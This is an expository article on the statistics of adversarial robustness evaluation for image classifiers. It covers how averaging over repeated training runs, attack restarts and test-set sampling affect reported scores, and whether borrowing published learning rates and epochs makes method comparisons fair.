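# Averaging Adversarial Robustness over Repeated Trials, and Whether Fixed Learning Rates and Epochs Make Comparisons Fair

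## What a robustness score measures and where its randomness comes from

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Papers that propose a defence usually compare it with older defences in a table of accuracies, with a note such as "Accuracies are averages over five trials, with learning rates and epochs as in the original papers."

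The sentence contains two separate claims. Averaging over five trials is meant to show that the new method did not win because of one lucky run. The borrowed learning rates and epochs are meant to show that the comparison is fair, with no careful tuning of the new method while its rivals were left poorly tuned.

Papers differ in how they describe their training settings and how they choose them. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, write that they "meticulously followed" the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the methods they compare against. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 110 epochs in one set of experiments to save time. It uses 200 when comparing with leading methods, "to ensure fairness", because that is their default. *SORA* (2026), a paper on defences that need less computation, takes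 the baselines' settings from the original publications. It uses three random seeds, as many as the available computing power allowed, but only one on the dataset that needed the most computation.

Whether either claim does its job depends on what kinds of error a robustness score contains, and that takes some definitions.

### What the score counts

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. The definition needs limits on the attacker, because an attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed. The threat model sets these limits by specifying the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge (everything about the model, or only its outputs for queried inputs) and capabilities. In the most common threat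 model for images, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Papers write this as an $\ell_\infty$ bound with $\epsilon = 8/255$, where $\ell_\infty$ means that only the largest single change counts.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained the same network ten times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They measured 84.85% clean accuracy and 50.80% robust accuracy.

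Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which depends on which inputs and errors are counted. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count successes only among inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that rule, the attack on the ten networks had a success rate of (84.85 − 50.80)/84.85, or about 40%. Counting every wrong answer and dividing by the whole test set gives 49% for the same networks.

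Robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack that finds no harmful perturbation for an image may have missed one that exists. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that every allowed perturbation leaves the classification correct. The true value lies between the two when both are measured for the same model, test set and threat model. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate, while no single adversarial example can refute a robust accuracy of 50%, which already means that the model misclassifies half the inputs under attack.

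The score also takes the worst allowed perturbation for each image and then averages over images, so it doesn't show much about which inputs are easiest to break. To find such inputs, Jung and Szyller gave a wrong label to 1% of the training images, choosing ones close to a decision boundary, and then tried to push each one back to its true label with a small perturbation. Under standard adversarial training, this worked on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%. Mislabelled images are unusual, so the gap does not carry over to natural inputs, but a model with a respectable average score can clearly still be very fragile at some points.

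### The training objective and one step of PGD

Most of the defences in question are forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

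Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\delta$ the perturbation, $S$ the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation. The defender chooses weights that minimize the average of this loss, which is the outer minimum.

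Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed set and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 8/255$, the step size $\alpha$ is 2/255, and the random start has raised one pixel value by 7/255. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and the attack uses only its sign. If the sign is positive for this pixel value, the step increases the change to 9/255, and the projection cuts it back to the limit of 8/255. Another pixel value that started with a change of −3/255 and has a negative sign moves to −5/255, which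 is within the limit. The attack updates all pixel values at once, then computes a new gradient at the resulting point.

After the last attack step, often the tenth, the training program updates the weights on the perturbed image with its correct label, as it would for an ordinary example. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the outer objective. The theorem's assumptions do not quite hold for real networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training is better support. With ten attack steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations where ordinary training takes one, which partly explains why papers report only three or five runs.

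The outer loop has several hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses and training does not learn. The values given here are the defaults of Gowal and colleagues. The batch size, here 128, is the number of images the optimiser uses for each update of the weights. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. It starts at 0.1, and the schedule, which is the plan for changing it, divides it by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 images, 200 epochs come to about 78,000 updates. Weight decay, here $5\times10^{-4}$, pulls all weights slightly towards zero during training.

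A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Researchers keep a validation set of images separate from the training and test sets, and use it to make choices such as which checkpoint to keep. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score instead of the last one. To choose the checkpoint, Gowal and colleagues attack 1,024 validation images with 40-step PGD during training.

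A random seed is the number that initializes a computer's pseudo-random number generator. In adversarial training, it determines the initial weights, the order of the images, their random crops and flips, and the random starting point of each training attack. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a study of object recognition, notes that runs still differ when the seed is fixed, because parallel operations on a graphics processor finish in a varying order.

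### Where luck enters

When discussing randomness, most authors mean differences between training runs, where a run is one complete training from one seed. The ten networks of Gowal and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 50.80%, with a spread of ±0.23 percentage points. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), ten networks of the same size, trained by a different recipe, reached 54.44% with a spread of ±0.39 points. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the sources of this randomness separately for non-adversarial training. On five tasks, it varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each, and held the rest fixed. The initial weights and the order of the data produced about the same amount of variance, each generally less than half as much as drawing a new sample of data.

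The attack is also random, because PGD starts from a random point. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single trained model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 40 steps of PGD. The same model kept 93.2% accuracy when the attack used one random start per image and 90.4% when it used 20. This drop is a little surprising, because in another experiment they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on individual images and found that the final losses were close together. The likely explanation is that a slightly better start is enough to change the result for an image that is already close to being misclassified.

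The effect of random starts can be larger. An external evaluation in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) used 100 steps with 1,000 random starts and reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack to 52.9%, compared with 57.2% for 100 steps from a single start. The lower figure comes from only 1,000 test images, so part of the drop may be due to which images were used.

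Restarts differ from averaging in that their purpose, according to *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), is to find the worst perturbation near each image. An attack from a single start gives a robustness score that varies slightly between runs and is too high on average. Averaging several such scores smooths out the variation but leaves the overestimate. The same paper also raises a problem with classifiers that are themselves random at test time, such as the one it proposes, which can also decline to answer. If even a clean image is submitted to that classifier often enough, it will probably be rejected at least once. The paper therefore fixes the classifier's noise for each series of attacks, so that chance rejections are not counted as successful attacks.

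That leaves the finite test set. A model that withstands attack on half of all possible images will not withstand it on exactly half of any 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues model this as a binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ test images, and they found that the formula matched the variation they saw on resampled data. At 50% accuracy it comes to 0.5 percentage points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and 1.6 points for a subset of 1,000.

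Half a point is more than the ±0.23 that Gowal and colleagues measured between training runs, but the two figures are consistent because all ten of their networks were tested on the same images. If those images happen to be slightly easy, all ten scores will be slightly high, and the spread between them won't reflect it.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The pieces fit into a simple model. Write the score of training run $i$ as

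$$s_i = R + b + t + r_i + a_i$$

where $R$ is the true robust accuracy that the recipe delivers on average, $b$ is the amount by which a weak attack flatters it, $t$ is the luck of the test set, and $r_i$ and $a_i$ are the luck of that training run and of that attack's starting points. Averaging $n$ runs leaves $R$, $b$ and $t$ exactly where they were. Only the last two terms shrink, and if the runs are independent they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$: five runs cut their typical size to about 45% of what it is for a single run.

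More runs give a better estimate of the mean, but they do not reduce the spread from one run to the next, because that spread comes from the training procedure. In the object-recognition study on small training sets, mean accuracy was 0.573 over 8 runs and 0.580 over 80, and the standard deviation was 0.03 in both cases.

Weak attacks can make $b$ much larger than the variation between seeds. Gowal and colleagues describe a large network, trained with a method called MART, that kept 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 60.63% against their stronger set of attacks. They attribute the gap to gradient masking, in which the gradients around an image no longer point towards the perturbations that would make the network misclassify it. An attack that follows gradients then misses those perturbations, although they still exist. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*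 (2025), a fast training method scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. The paper's AutoAttack figures are averages over three seeds, and the error margins it gives for robust accuracy at smaller perturbations run from 0.12 to 0.68 points. Using such a margin as the uncertainty of the PGD score would understate the error by a factor of more than ten.

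Using the same attack on every method in the table cancels the overestimate of robustness only if the attack is equally weak against all of them. Gowal and colleagues compared two versions of adversarial training that differed in the loss the training attack maximises. The version with a margin loss led by 54.72% to 53.87% against 40-step PGD, but trailed by 48.79% to 50.80% against the stronger attacks. Five runs of each version under the weaker attack might well have confirmed the wrong winner with a small error bar.

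A badly tuned baseline also distorts the comparison, by making $R$ too low for the older method. The best-known case is in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 had 48.6% robust accuracy at the last epoch. TRADES, a newer method that penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed images, had a published figure of 56.6%. But robust accuracy can fall after an early peak in adversarial training, and when Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of plain PGD training, it scored 56.8%. The apparent eight-point lead had come from the choice of checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues later used early stopping for both methods and a stronger test, and found TRADES ahead by 51.91% to 50.80%. So TRADES probably does have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the comparison with an overtrained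 baseline implied. Repeating the overtrained baseline five times would have given a more precise estimate of its last-epoch accuracy without correcting the bias in the comparison.

The new method can also be at a disadvantage. *SORA* ran without any tuning on its most computationally demanding dataset, while the baselines used published settings where these existed.

The distinction between random and systematic error is less clear for tuning than for attacks. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of several search methods, and found that randomness in the search caused on average about as much variance as randomness in the initial weights. Researchers can average out this variation if they repeat the search for every run. If they search once, or copy hyperparameters from another group, and then train five models, all five share whatever error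 the search introduced, and averaging can't remove it. Papers on adversarial robustness nearly always use a single search or copied hyperparameters.

### Two meanings of "trial"

In papers on defences, a trial is usually a training run, in which researchers retrain the model from a new seed and measure it again. In work on attacks, and in most work on language models, a trial is one attempt to break a fixed model. *RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on existing defences, reports means and standard deviations of success rates over three random seeds, which vary the attack. In the literature on tuning, a trial is one tested combination of hyperparameters.

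Repeated training runs and repeated attacks need different summaries. The mean over five training runs is a sensible summary because each run is a sample of what the recipe produces. Averaging five attacks on one model can understate the risk, since the attacker may need only one success. If each attack independently succeeds with a probability of 20%, the average success rate is 20%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 67%. The error bars also depend on what was repeated. A small standard deviation over five attacks on one trained model shows that the attack is repeatable, but it doesn't show what a second training run would have scored.

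## The case for averaging over repeated training runs

A paper that proposes a defence recommends a training procedure, and people who run that procedure with their own seeds and hardware won't get exactly the network that the paper measured. "Method A is more robust than method B" is therefore a claim about all the models that each method tends to produce, and one training run is a single draw from them. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, formalise this for reinforcement learning by treating a method's performance as a random variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each run as one value of it.

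A single run gives a rough estimate of $\mu$ and no information about $\sigma$. A reader who sees one method at 51.3% and another at 50.8% can't tell whether the half-point difference is large compared with the variation between runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that researchers who ignore this uncertainty may adopt methods that don't help or drop good ones that had an unlucky run.

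Averaging over a number of runs fixed in advance also stops researchers from reporting only the best one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points across their ten networks, so reporting the best of five would raise a method's score by about 0.27 points on average without making the method any better.

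An average over repeated training runs is of little help to someone who plans to use one particular trained network, because they need that network's score. Bouthillier and colleagues note that when a given model is not retrained, the choice of test data is the only remaining source of variation.

### Where the number five comes from

Averaging over repeated training runs is older than most of the robustness literature, and its history is best documented in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) listed the number of runs behind seven earlier papers. Three averaged over five runs, two used as few as three, and two reported only their top few runs. Henderson and colleagues used five runs themselves "to ensure fairness", but gave no calculation to support that number.

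Averaging over five runs can still give a misleading comparison. "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports ten training runs of the same algorithm with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). The paper concludes that no specific number of runs can be recommended for all cases, and suggests using power analysis to calculate how many runs a given comparison needs.

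One striking split shows that such an accident can happen, but not how often. Colas and colleagues measured the rate. They first compared two groups of five seeds from the same program and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). Next they drew many pairs of small groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often a test found a significant difference. With five runs per group and an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was somewhat higher than 5% for Welch's t-test and about 10% for a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores. So with a suitable test, five runs per group do not produce false positives at a disastrous rate.

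Missing real differences was the larger problem. When Colas and colleagues compared two real variants of an algorithm, they calculated that five runs of each had a 51% chance of missing a difference of the size they had observed. Ten runs of each would reduce that chance to 19%. They ran ten of each and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0037).

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the small numbers of runs to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games and moved the field to benchmarks that need much more computing. Five or fewer runs then became common. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor (GPU). Their own study used 100 runs for each of five algorithms on a set of 26 games that needs less computing. Estimating the usual summary score reliably took 50 to 100 runs, and the published ranking of two of the algorithms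 was probably reversed.

None of these works derives the number five, and the only reason any of them gives for staying near it is the resources that more runs require. When they do calculate how many runs are needed, the number is larger and depends on the task. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 runs just to estimate the spread of results.

Papers on adversarial robustness also use five runs, although nothing shows that they took the number from reinforcement learning. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), for example, reports the median and standard deviation over "5 repeated trials of adversarial training". The amount of computation required is a good enough explanation here too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measures computation in forward passes, or single evaluations of the network,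 which is more precise than counting gradient computations. An ordinary training update takes the equivalent of about three forward passes. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. With ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, an update takes about 27, or nine times as much computation as an ordinary update.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training one wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD takes about four days on a Titan X, a GPU of that period. At that rate, five runs each of two methods take 40 GPU-days, and twenty runs each take 160. Newer hardware reduces these times, but adversarial training still takes the same multiple of ordinary training time.

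### What five runs can establish

Suppose $n$ runs of a method score $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Their mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

and the standard error and the 95% interval for the true mean $\mu$ are

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard deviation describes how far single runs lie from their mean, while the standard error describes how far the mean of $n$ runs typically lies from $\mu$. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from the t distribution. It is 1.96 for a very large number of runs but rises to 2.78 for five, because $s$ is uncertain with few runs.

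With $s = 0.23$ points and five runs, the standard error is 0.10 and the interval is ±0.29. A table could correctly print ±0.23, ±0.10 or ±0.29 after the same mean. Henderson and colleagues show standard errors, while the 2020 robustness paper shows standard deviations. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to using standard errors to describe how much a method varies, because extra runs shrink them towards zero.

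A comparison of two methods has to allow for luck on both sides. If both have a standard deviation of 0.23 and five runs each, the smallest difference between their means that counts as significant at the 5% level is

$$t_{8}\; s\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} = 2.31 \times 0.23 \times 0.632 \approx 0.34$$

This version assumes equal spreads. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, which drops that assumption and gives the same threshold when the observed spreads are equal.

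A method that is truly better by 0.34 points will clear this threshold only about half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the usual target, the true difference has to be about 0.47 points, or two standard deviations. If a method is better by only 0.2 points and only differences above 0.34 count as significant, every significant result will overstate the gain by more than two thirds.

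Whether five runs are enough therefore depends on the size of the gain relative to the spread. A standard approximation for the number of runs per method is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and the two numbers stand for the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies it with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 5-point gain then needs 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain about 99. At 0.23 points, the same formula gives 4 runs for a gain of half a point (the t distribution raises this to 5), 21 for 0.2 points and 84 for 0.1.

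In 100 runs each of several systems, Tanaka and Mahmood found that ordinary classifiers varied less from run to run than reinforcement-learning systems did, so image classifiers shouldn't be assumed to vary as much as the alarming examples from reinforcement learning. If 0.23 is typical of adversarial training, five runs are a reasonable choice for checking gains of half a point or more, though this accounts only for luck in training.

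Five runs are also a poor way to find out whether 0.23 is typical. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from five runs, so an observed 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.14 to 0.66. If the true value were 0.66, two methods with five runs each would have to differ by about 1.3 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In one example from Colas and colleagues, researchers who underestimate the spread from a five-run pilot study conclude that they need only 7 runs per method when they need 17.

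These intervals also assume that the scores are roughly normal, but a test rejected normality for about two thirds of the score distributions from Tanaka and Mahmood's reinforcement-learning systems. In one task, 30% of the runs failed outright while the rest did well. Five runs of a method like that have a 17% chance of including no failures, in which case the error bar would not reflect the risk of failure. However, Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution fitted the run-to-run variation well in their five supervised tasks, so the t interval is probably a fair approximation for most classifiers, except those whose training method occasionally collapses.

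The formulas can be applied to results from Cho and colleagues, who trained their method for unbalanced data five times on a version of CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) in which some classes have few training images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 22.42, 22.23, 22.27, 22.12 and 22.52%, with a mean of 22.31% and an interval of about ±0.2 points. The paper's main table gives the first run's score, 22.42%, and the paper reports repeated runs only for its own method. The strongest rival on this measure, adversarial weight perturbation, has a single score of 21.85%. If its runs vary as much as those of the new method, the new method's mean lead of 0.46 points is at the edge of significance, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rival's single run. Three runs of each method would have given a more precise comparison than five of one and one of the other. The paper's main claim concerns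 the rare classes, where its method leads the best rival in the table by more than 5 points, which is too much for chance variation in training to plausibly explain.

### The test set as a second sample

The variation discussed so far comes from training. The finite test set adds its own standard error, about 0.5 points for 10,000 images at 50% accuracy. The two kinds of error can differ greatly in size. In Cho and colleagues' five runs, accuracy under attack on the ten rarest classes had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. Those classes have 1,000 test images in total, which at 18% accuracy gives a standard error of 1.2 points, about ten times as large.

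Runs and images are separate levels of sampling, so more of one can't make up for too few of the other. Five models tested on 10,000 images produce 50,000 predictions. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The real figure is close to 0.5, and would hardly change with a hundred runs, because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others.

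Comparisons are in a better position than single scores, provided that both models face the same images. An unusually easy test set raises both scores, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. What remains depends on the images on which the two models disagree. Let $a$ be the share of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and $b$ the share that only model B does. The difference in accuracy is $a-b$, and its standard error is

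$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Two models might each have an accuracy near 50% on the same 10,000 images, with only A correct on 5.25% of them and only B correct on 4.75%. A's lead is then 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.32. The standard error would have been 0.71 if each model had been tested on its own 10,000 images. Using the same images cuts it by more than half, but the lead could still be due to chance. On a subset of 1,000 images, the paired standard error would be 1.0 point, so a lead of less than about 2 points would be weak evidence that one model is better. Calculating the paired standard error requires the results for each image, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

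The sources of variation to include in the error bar depend on the claim. A claim that a method does better on the standard CIFAR-10 test images only has to account for variation between training runs. A broader claim that it does better on images of this kind also has to account for variation in the choice of test images. Suppose pairing and averaging over five models per method reduce the image part of the error to 0.3 points. The run part was 0.15 points in the earlier example, so the combined error is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.15^2} \approx 0.34$ points. A difference would then have to reach roughly 0.7 points to be significant, twice the threshold from the runs alone.

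### Changing more than the seed

Bouthillier and colleagues argue that if repeated runs are meant to average out arbitrary choices, they should vary more than the seed for the weights. Their five tasks were image classification on CIFAR-10, image segmentation, two language tasks and a prediction task from immunology. To vary the data, they drew new training sets at random from the pooled images or texts and tested on examples they had left out. Redrawing the data changed the results more than new initial weights did. Repeating the hyperparameter search, with up to 200 combinations tried each time, changed them about as much as new weights did.

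The ideal experiment would therefore redo everything for each run, including the search, which hardly anyone can afford. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate what is lost when all runs share one search. The shared choice makes their scores correlated, and if $\rho$ is the average correlation, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term vanishes as $k$ grows. With $\rho = 0.5$, the mean of five runs has a variance of $0.6\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\,\sigma^2$ if the runs were independent. Adding more runs cannot reduce the variance below $0.5\,\sigma^2$, which is the variance of the mean of two independent runs.

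When only the initial weights changed between runs, up to 100 runs were worth about two ideal ones, even in the task where this helped most. When only the data split changed, they were worth between two and ten, depending on the task. When everything except the hyperparameters changed, they were worth between two and 100. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure.

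This is why they advise varying as many things at once as possible. Holding the data order or the split constant across runs, as a careful experimenter normally would, only hides its effect on the score. Varying it increases the spread between runs but reduces the error of the mean, and it requires no extra training because every run has to start from scratch anyway.

The advice is compatible with pairing, in which the experimenter draws new conditions for each pair of runs and gives both methods the same conditions within the pair. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, did this for the initial weights. For each of three network designs, they drew 20 sets of starting weights and used each set to train one network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, so that a lucky start could not favour one dataset. This many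 runs was feasible partly because they used ordinary training and a one-step attack. If two methods need different network designs, their starting weights no longer correspond, but according to Bouthillier and colleagues, pairing still does no harm.

By this standard, the usual five trials in a robustness paper are a partial repetition, because they all use the same hyperparameters and the same division into training and test images. Keeping the division the same allows comparison with published scores, which a paper that resampled CIFAR-10 for every run would give up. It is also unclear how well the measurements apply to adversarial training, since none of the five tasks involved it.

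Bouthillier and colleagues also suggest estimating how often method A beats method B in a single paired run. They propose calling A better if the data rule out an even chance and are compatible with A winning at least 75% of the time. Detecting a true winning rate of 75%, with a 5% risk of missing it, takes 29 runs of each method. If each method's results have a spread of 0.23 points, that winning rate corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 points, which five runs of each would detect only about a quarter of the time. At four GPU-days per run, the 29 pairs would take 232 GPU-days.

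## Fairness as identical settings and fairness as equal tuning effort

Averaging can't correct hyperparameters that all five runs share, so the claim of fairness depends on the part of the usual note about learning rates and epochs. That part is harder to judge because researchers use "the same hyperparameters" to describe three different experiments.

### Three experiments behind one phrase

Sometimes each method keeps the settings its own authors published, as *SORA* does for its baselines. Every method then appears in the form its authors recommended, but the learning rate, data augmentation and length of training can differ from row to row. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) includes such a table for CIFAR-100. The best score in it, 29.80% against AutoAttack, comes from another group's 400-epoch recipe with more elaborate augmentation.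 The paper's own method scores 29.54% after 100 epochs with plain padding and cropping. These two figures don't show which method would score higher with equal training.

Other papers train every method with a common recipe: one learning rate, one schedule, one number of epochs. This keeps the numbers constant, but not how well they suit each method. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, describe the same habit for the hyperparameter that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Many forms of adversarial training minimise a weighted sum

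$$(1-\lambda)\,L_c + \lambda\, L_a$$

where $L_c$ is the loss on clean images and $L_a$ is a loss that grows when the model is easy to attack. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ to a default and compare different models at that value. But $L_a$ is not the same quantity in plain PGD training as in TRADES. Equal weights can therefore leave one method with more robustness and less clean accuracy than another, even if neither is better overall.

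The last variant is common when a new method is a modification of an old one. The authors keep the old method's settings and change only the component they are proposing. But a new loss term or schedule usually adds a hyperparameter that has no earlier value to inherit, so the authors have to choose one. If they report only that learning rates and epochs follow the original paper, readers can't tell how they chose that value.

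### The case for leaving settings alone

The best argument for fixed settings is that settings published before a method existed cannot have been chosen to favor it. An author who is free to adjust the learning rate, schedule, weight decay and epoch count can try twenty combinations for the new method and two for its rival, and the results table will look the same as if both had been tuned equally. Using previously published settings removes most of that freedom.

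Inherited settings also make a result easier to interpret. If two methods differ in only one component, the difference between their average scores is the effect of that component under those settings. Had the authors tuned each method separately, the difference would also have included the effect of other changes, such as a new learning rate.

Keeping the published settings also lets researchers check their work. Rerunning an older method with those settings should reproduce its published score, apart from the usual variation between runs. A larger discrepancy points to a mistake in the code or the evaluation. Researchers who retune the baseline lose this check unless they also run the original settings.

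Fixed settings also save compute. A PGD training run takes four GPU-days on older hardware, so trying 20 settings for one method takes 80 GPU-days before the five final runs begin.

In a small search, leaving some hyperparameters at their published defaults can even work better than tuning them all. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues, 2019) studied optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. One was Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. On the classification tasks, in searches of up to 16 trials (tested combinations of hyperparameters), tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving the rest at the recommended values gave better results on average than tuning everything. The same was true of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and weight decay.

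### How a borrowed setting can favour one side

One objection to identical settings is that a value tuned for one method may be wrong for another. The clearest measurements of this come from language model training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard optimizer in that field, with ten alternatives. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

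Inherited settings can hide a real improvement. Ghiasi and colleagues combined adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with ASAM, an optimizer that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. With the usual weight decay of 0.0005, the combination scored 22.55% against AutoAttack, practically the same as the 22.53% of ordinary adversarial training (which ran for 200 epochs instead of 100), so ASAM appeared to do nothing for robustness. The score rose to 26.38% with a weight decay of 0.00281, found by a further search. Ordinary adversarial training with that weight decay and the same 100 epochs reached 23.4%, so ASAM added about 3 points once it had a suitable setting.

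Defenders of inherited settings can reasonably reply that if the settings suit the baseline and the new method still wins, tuning the new method could only increase its lead. Methods that win such a conservative comparison therefore deserve to, although some good methods will lose.

The reply depends on the baseline's settings being close to its best ones. Wen and colleagues found that this was false for the GPT-3 recipe, which several papers on new optimizers had used for their AdamW baseline. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, measured by the text it needed to reach a given loss. Papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Against the tuned version, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

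Authors usually develop a new method under the inherited settings, trying variants and keeping the one that works. By publication, they may have adapted the method to those settings about as thoroughly as a search would have tuned the settings. The new method is then at much less of a disadvantage than it appears, and authors don't report the work that went into adapting it.

Inherited settings are a reasonable way to test the narrower, still useful claim that the modification helps people who already use this recipe. They give much weaker support to the claim that the new method beats the old one at its best.

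Comparing methods at their original settings is even harder when their papers also evaluate them differently. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines training methods meant to keep predictions correct under most random perturbations, rather than under the worst one. The papers that introduced these methods used different metrics and compared them with only a few kinds of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained 222 models with 13 methods and evaluated them all with the same set of metrics. In most cases, ordinary adversarial training handled random perturbations better than the methods designed for them. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of the missing baselines, but it does show that the original tables were weak evidence of how the methods compare.

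### The expected best of n trials

The alternative is to give every method the same tuning effort. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, says researchers must allocate the same computational budget to all methods, especially when they have different numbers of hyperparameters.

Suppose a researcher draws hyperparameters at random, trains a model with each combination and keeps the best. Let $V$ be the score of one random trial and $F(v)$ the probability that it is at most $v$. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is, so

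$$P(\text{best} \le v) = F(v)^n$$

The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is the difference between this value and the same expression for the next lower score, $v^-$. Multiplying by $v$ and summing gives the expected best score:

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\left(F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\right)$$

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived this formula and proposed that papers report it as a curve over $n$.

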